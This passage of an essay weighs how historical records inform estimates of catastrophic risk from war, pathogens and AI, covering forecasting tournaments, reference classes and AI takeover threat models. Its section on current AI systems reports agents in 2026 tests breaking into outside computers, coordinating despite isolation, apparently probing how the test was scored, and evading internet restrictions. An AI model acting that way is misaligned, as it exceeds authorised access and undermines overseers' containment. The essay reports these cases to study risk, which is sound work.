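We can test the curve on a smaller disaster. On Grilo's figures, it implies that conflict should kill a tenth of humanity in about one year out of every 4 million. An all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1980s could have killed that many people, especially if smoke from burning cities had ruined harvests. To trust the curve, we would have to believe that the chance of such a war was below 1 in 4 million a year, but Kennedy thought a single crisis had at least a 1 in 3 chance of ending in war.

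This doesn't show that a nuclear war would cause extinction. Killing everyone is much harder than killing a tenth of humanity. Grilo's separate estimate for nuclear war is also tiny, at about 1 in 1.8 billion a year, though that is roughly 60 times the figure from his curve. Whether the nuclear estimate is too low depends on what nuclear war would do to people, cities and food supplies, and we can't learn that from the wars of the seventeenth century.

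### Biological weapons and laboratory escapes

Several states have developed biological weapons, but few people are known to have died from them since 1945. The largest programme was the Soviet Union's, which employed tens of thousands of people and continued in secret after the country signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in 1994 that the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the facility.

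The low death toll is partly evidence of restraint. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union never used its arsenal in a major war. But these weapons are hard to control and could infect the side that released them, so this restraint is weaker evidence of how people who don't care whether they survive would act. The Sverdlovsk toll was also low because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, unlike smallpox, which the same programme produced.

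Most known escapes from civilian laboratories have also killed few people. In 1978, a medical photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham caught smallpox and became the last person known to have died of the disease. In 2004, SARS escaped from a laboratory in Beijing and infected nine people, one of whom died. In both cases, health workers traced and isolated the patients' contacts, which is evidence that safeguards can work even after a germ has escaped.

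One earlier event may have been far worse. In 1977, an influenza virus almost identical to strains from the 1950s spread around the world. Influenza changes quickly, so a virus that had circulated for twenty years should have looked different. Many scientists think it came from a laboratory freezer, perhaps through a vaccine trial. By one estimate, it killed about 700,000 people.

If that explanation is right, this one event caused more than 99.9% of the deaths from all the cases above. Someone reviewing laboratory accidents in 1976 could have found many staff infections and concluded that escapes kill a handful of people at most. The origin of COVID-19 matters even more to the count, and it is still disputed. If the virus came from a laboratory, it killed about twenty times as many people as the 1977 influenza, based on the World Health Organization's estimate of about 15 million excess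 deaths in 2020 and 2021.

These germs were all natural or nearly so, unlike the modified mousepox. Beckstead and Ord point out that engineering a virus takes much less equipment and knowledge than building a nuclear weapon. Counting past escapes can help estimate how often germs get out of laboratories, but the number of people the worst escape could kill depends mainly on which germs the laboratories hold.

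## How forecasters use the record for artificial intelligence and engineered pathogens

Forecasters who estimate the risk from AI or engineered pathogens have to decide how much weight to give the historical record. They disagree about this, and their estimates for engineered pathogens alone differ by a factor of more than 300.

### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 from natural causes and about 1 in 6 from all causes. He bases the natural figure on humanity's long survival and on how often asteroids strike and volcanoes erupt. His estimate of the total risk is almost 1,700 times as high, and no past frequency supports it.

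Ord attributes more than half of the total risk to "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values. He puts that risk at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, unforeseen dangers at another 1 in 30, and a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and permanent dystopia at 1 in 50. He puts nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. He has explained the AI figure as about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by about a 20% chance that they will then lose control of their future.

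Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. That margin matters most for AI. If we treat the dangers as independent and change only the AI figure by a factor of three, the total risk ranges from about 12% to 36%. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, whose author admires the book, describes a factor of three as surprisingly precise for such a subject. It also points out that Ord doesn't define "unaligned AI". The term might cover only an AI that seizes power, or it might also cover an obedient AI used by a tyrant and a gradual shift to a future that machines control.

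Other critics think the pathogen figure is far too high. If humanity needs about 7,000 survivors to recover, a germ would have to cause the deaths of more than 99.9999% of people. Ebola, among the deadliest germs that spread between people, kills up to about 90% of those it infects. Engineering a worse germ may involve a trade-off between how easily it spreads and how deadly it is. In one of the experiments that made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, none of the ferrets that caught it that way died. The makers would also struggle to test such a germ on people without being noticed. These are good reasons to think extinction from a single germ is unlikely, but Ord's figure also covers a collapse from which survivors never recover.

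Errors in the estimates tend to inflate both the highest risk and the total in any list of this kind. Suppose ten dangers each have a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and an honest forecaster is equally likely to put each one ten times too high or ten times too low. The chance that at least one estimate is too high is 99.9%, so the danger at the top of the list will almost certainly show a risk of 1%. The estimated total will average about 5%, compared with a true total of 1%. The remedy is to pull uncertain estimates towards the level typical for such dangers. Finding that level requires a reference class, and Ord did not use one.

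### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, asked a larger group of 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two, and 80 were experts. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. The institute paid them for accuracy and persuasive arguments. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, it scored the long-range answers by how well each person predicted what the other participants would say.

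The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts the median estimate of total extinction risk by 2100 at 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which includes extinction, the medians were 9% and 20%.

| Danger | Ord, existential catastrophe in the next century | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Specialists in each danger, extinction by 2100 |
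|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Ord's column covers more outcomes than the others. Ord would count a world in which AI permanently rules over billions of living people, but the tournament's definition of extinction from AI required that fewer than 5,000 people survive. The pathogen row is less reliable than the rest. The institute asked about pathogens in separate surveys because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information, and only seven biorisk experts completed the final one.

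Ord and the superforecasters also rank the dangers differently. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters think nuclear war is about seven times as dangerous as engineered pathogens. One possible reason is that nuclear weapons have a history of use and near misses, so forecasters who start from past cases have some evidence to work from.

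In their written reasons about AI, teams with low estimates stressed how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone, including the two million inhabitants of the Sahara and the roughly ten thousand people in tribes without outside contact. One team thought extinction very improbable "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". Others noted that AI enthusiasts had for decades predicted human-level machines too early. Forecasters with high estimates cited the long and rapid growth in computing power. The historical evidence could therefore support either conclusion, depending on which trend a forecaster extrapolated.

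Much of the gap came from disagreement about whether the technology would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
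| Extinction by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

These answers come from a smaller group, with only 21 to 23 experts, and the later questions defined extinction less precisely. But most of the disagreement disappeared once both groups assumed that AGI would exist and looked a century further ahead.

The exact numbers on both sides may be unreliable. When the institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% if people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million if they answered in odds. Participants in the tournament were more used to probabilities, but nobody tested how much the wording affected them. The experts were also not a random sample. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

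### Why discussion did not settle it

Four months of argument barely changed the participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody can check their forecasts for decades. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

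The institute tried again with a smaller group and published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for about two months. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The two groups mostly agreed about what would happen by 2030. They were also fairly close on the next 1,000 years, when the worried group put the chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI at about 40% and the sceptics put it at about 30%.

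The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so they wanted strong evidence from anyone who predicted extinction within a lifetime. The worried participants thought that building something more capable than people was reason enough to expect trouble. The two groups disagreed about the reference class for AI, with the sceptics comparing it to earlier technologies and the worried group to the arrival of a more intelligent species.

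Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found a similar pattern without bringing anyone together. They used language models to analyse what guests on a popular podcast had said about AI, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. LeCun, for instance, reasons from history that countermeasures follow every technological breakthrough. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance. Both claims are consistent with the past, because every breakthrough so far has left people alive to develop countermeasures.

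### How the nearer forecasts turned out

By 2025, the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

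Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the full set of questions, partly because both expected too much from climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. That rule is close to the simplest form of the argument from humanity's record. It did well because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. It would have failed badly on AI, the subject that is changing fastest, so its success on most subjects does not make it a good guide to AI.

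The institute found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy about 2025 and their beliefs about long-term risk by 2100. The superforecasters' errors matter mainly because their low risk estimates depended partly on expecting AGI to arrive late. Based on their own conditional answers, learning that AGI will exist by 2070 should raise their estimate from 0.225% to 1%, which is still far below Ord's.

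In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the institute said recent test results suggested that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* applied the same approach to disease. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind modern chatbots, gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts didn't expect a model to match the virologists before 2030, but tests in 2025 suggested that one already could.

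We can compare the experts' starting estimate of 0.3% a year, which excludes the effect of AI, with the history of laboratory escapes. If the 1977 influenza came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, there has been at least one such epidemic in the 81 years since 1945, or about 1.2% a year, which is four times the experts' estimate. If both the 1977 virus and COVID-19 had natural origins, there may have been none. The base rate therefore depends on the disputed origin of one or two outbreaks.

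### Five reference classes for advanced AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to establish what a forecaster should believe about AI before considering any detailed argument about it. He collected sets of past cases that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to, and worked out the chance of human extinction within 50 years that each set implied.

| Past cases | Weighted average | Reason to use them | Reason to doubt them |
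|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met a much more capable species | 6.7% | Most arguments about AI are about intelligence in general | Animals died from hunting and disease, which may have no parallel in AI |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | 3.9% | AI is plainly an invention | Someone has to decide which inventions looked threatening |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | Good data exist | A faulty car is very unlike an AI with the wrong goals |
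| AI systems so far | 0.07% | They are AI's closest relatives | The estimate stretches small accidents to 8 billion deaths |
| Other proposed causes of extinction | 0.005% | All such risks are lower if people are hard to wipe out | Asteroids don't pursue goals |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest, and some of the figures measure different things. The figure for products is the share with a serious defect, so it gives the risk of extinction only if a serious defect in AI would kill everyone.

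Choices within each class matter almost as much. Freitas-Groff starts one estimate from the loss of about half of all large mammal species after humans arrived. A pessimist could put the risk at 50% on that basis. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and he knows of no case in which the other seven drove a species extinct. The average for a newly arrived great ape is therefore one-eighth of 50%, or 6.25%. Among some 450 species of primate, it is 0.11%. The three figures use the same evidence about extinctions and differ only in whether humans are counted alone, among great apes or among primates.

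The estimate from earlier inventions has the same weakness. Freitas-Groff uses a relative of Laplace's rule in which the chance of ruin after n harmless cases is

0.5/(n + 1)

His lowest figure, 0.61%, comes from applying the formula to 81 inventions. His highest, 6.3%, corresponds to about seven, because he also grouped the inventions into broad categories. The answer can change tenfold depending on whether inventions such as dynamite and the machine gun count as separate trials or as a single "weapons" trial.

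Different ways of combining the classes put the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff also estimated how much of humanity's present resources AI might control, using comparisons such as the share that governments and companies control now. Those estimates range from 5% to 60%, so the cases suggest that people are much more likely to lose power to AI than to die out because of it. He thinks the risk of existential catastrophe should lie between the two sets of results.

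Critics call this kind of exercise "reference class tennis" because each side answers the other's example with a different one. Freitas-Groff replies that a wide range is still useful because it shows what someone has to believe to reach a given number. A forecaster who puts the risk near 5% is relying on something like the fate of the large mammals or a short list of dangerous inventions, while one who puts it near 1 in 20,000 is comparing AI to an asteroid. This is a fair defence of using reference classes to begin an argument. He describes his own work as rough and encourages people to adjust the results in light of other evidence.

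### The case against extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use such probabilities at all. They describe three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier drivers, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike partly from physics. Extinction from AI has no comparable set of past cases and no established theory, which leaves only the third way, personal judgment expressed as a number.

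They also argue that nobody can show that they are good at forecasting such events. Someone who correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 230 unrelated disasters still has a 10% chance of seeing none of them. It would therefore take hundreds of resolved forecasts to show that the true risks were much lower than 1%, and nobody would survive to score a forecast of extinction that came true.

In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor instead compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet, which took decades to change most of the economy. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to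 find and fix failures. They recommend making society more resilient to many kinds of harm, a policy that doesn't depend on a precise estimate of the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of numerical estimates is persuasive, and the spread of Freitas-Groff's results supports it, but it applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. A government that does nothing about a danger is treating it as small, and it needs grounds for that even if it never writes down a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that governments have to set priorities and are right to spend little effort on alien invasions. Comparing AI to electricity also means choosing a reference class, and motors and light bulbs are poor comparisons for any danger that comes from a system pursuing its own goals.

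The slow spread of earlier technologies is reassuring mainly about harms that require wide adoption. A person who uses AI to design a pathogen needs only one copy of the AI. An AI system can also cause harm while its developer is still testing it, and has already done so on a small scale.

### The short record of current AI systems

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so powerful language models have a record of about three and a half years. By the one-in-ten standard, that record rules out only annual risks above about 48%.

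Even this overstates the evidence, because the systems have changed so much. METR, an organization that tests AI, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours, roughly 200 times as long as GPT-4. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and says its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

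This figure doubles about every four months, according to several recent estimates. If that is right, only the last four months or so provide evidence about systems at least half as capable as the newest ones on this measure. An annual risk of 99.9% would still leave a one in ten chance of getting through four months. If we use one in ten as the cutoff, four months without a catastrophe rule out only annual risks higher than that.

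Counting deaths doesn't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal notes that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. A curve fitted to them would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe present systems, not the future ones people worry about.

Smaller failures are more informative because there are more of them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organizations' computers without authorization during tests. METR investigated the largest case and found that about 700 agents had taken part. The developers had meant to keep the agents isolated, but the agents had exchanged messages and worked together. Coordination is one of the properties Steinhardt found in the causes of past catastrophes.

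These intrusions are evidence that agents can exceed their instructions, and that developers don't always notice in time. They killed nobody, and METR concluded that the agents in the largest case were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The companies eventually found the intrusions and stopped them, which is some evidence that the safeguards work. As with nuclear near misses, an estimate of the risk has to take account of both the intrusions and the fact that they were stopped.

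Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that developers will one day lose control of their systems. If such intrusions are twice as likely in that case as they would be otherwise, the estimate rises to 18%. If successful containment is 1.5 times as likely when developers will keep control as when they won't, the estimate then falls to 13%. Both factors are guesses, and another person could reasonably choose ones that bring the estimate below 10%.

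OpenAI's later record is some evidence that developers learn from such accidents, although its systems were still causing them in new ways. The company paused part of its training after the largest intrusion and strengthened its controls. In September 2026, it reported that another agent had got around restrictions on its internet access.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers already price some events that have never occurred. American law requires them to consider terrorist attacks without precedent, and in 2024 the government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar approach for AI.

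Carpenter and colleagues want to correct what they call the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who wrote that a man thinks the largest river he has seen is the largest there is. An analyst who relies only on past losses makes the same mistake. Carpenter and colleagues sort possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They aim to imagine as many disasters in the last group as possible before those disasters happen.

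Carpenter and colleagues have one team write detailed scenarios, including what would cause each disaster and what might stop it. A separate team of underwriters, the people who set insurance prices, then estimates how probable each scenario is and how much damage it would do. The teams are separate so that the person who invents a frightening story doesn't also decide how likely it is. Decision-makers combine the results, and the teams repeat the process as the technology changes.

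In the simplest version of their model, the total loss over a period is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of disasters in that period and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected loss per year is the average number of disasters a year multiplied by the average loss from each.

Suppose AI accidents so far have happened twice a year and cost $5 million each. An analyst who uses only that record will expect losses of $10 million a year. If the writers then describe an attack on a power grid that would cost $20 billion, and the underwriters give it a 1 in 400 chance each year, the expected loss rises by $50 million to $60 million a year, although nothing new has happened. Describing a scenario can also lower an estimate. Someone who vaguely fears that AI will make the banking system collapse may work through the steps and find that several are very improbable.

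The method makes people state their assumptions, so others can challenge the 1 in 400 or the $20 billion separately. But the underwriters would still be guessing at first, because they have no claims to learn from. No procedure can price a disaster that nobody has thought of. Detailed stories can also mislead underwriters. Psychologists have found that people often judge a vivid chain of events to be more probable than a single step in it, although a chain can't be more probable than any of its steps.

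Extinction is an especially poor fit for insurance. Underwriters who set the price of storm damage too low lose money on claims and learn from it. They would have no such losses to learn from if they underestimated the chance of extinction, because they would collect premiums every year until it happened and nobody would be left to make a claim.
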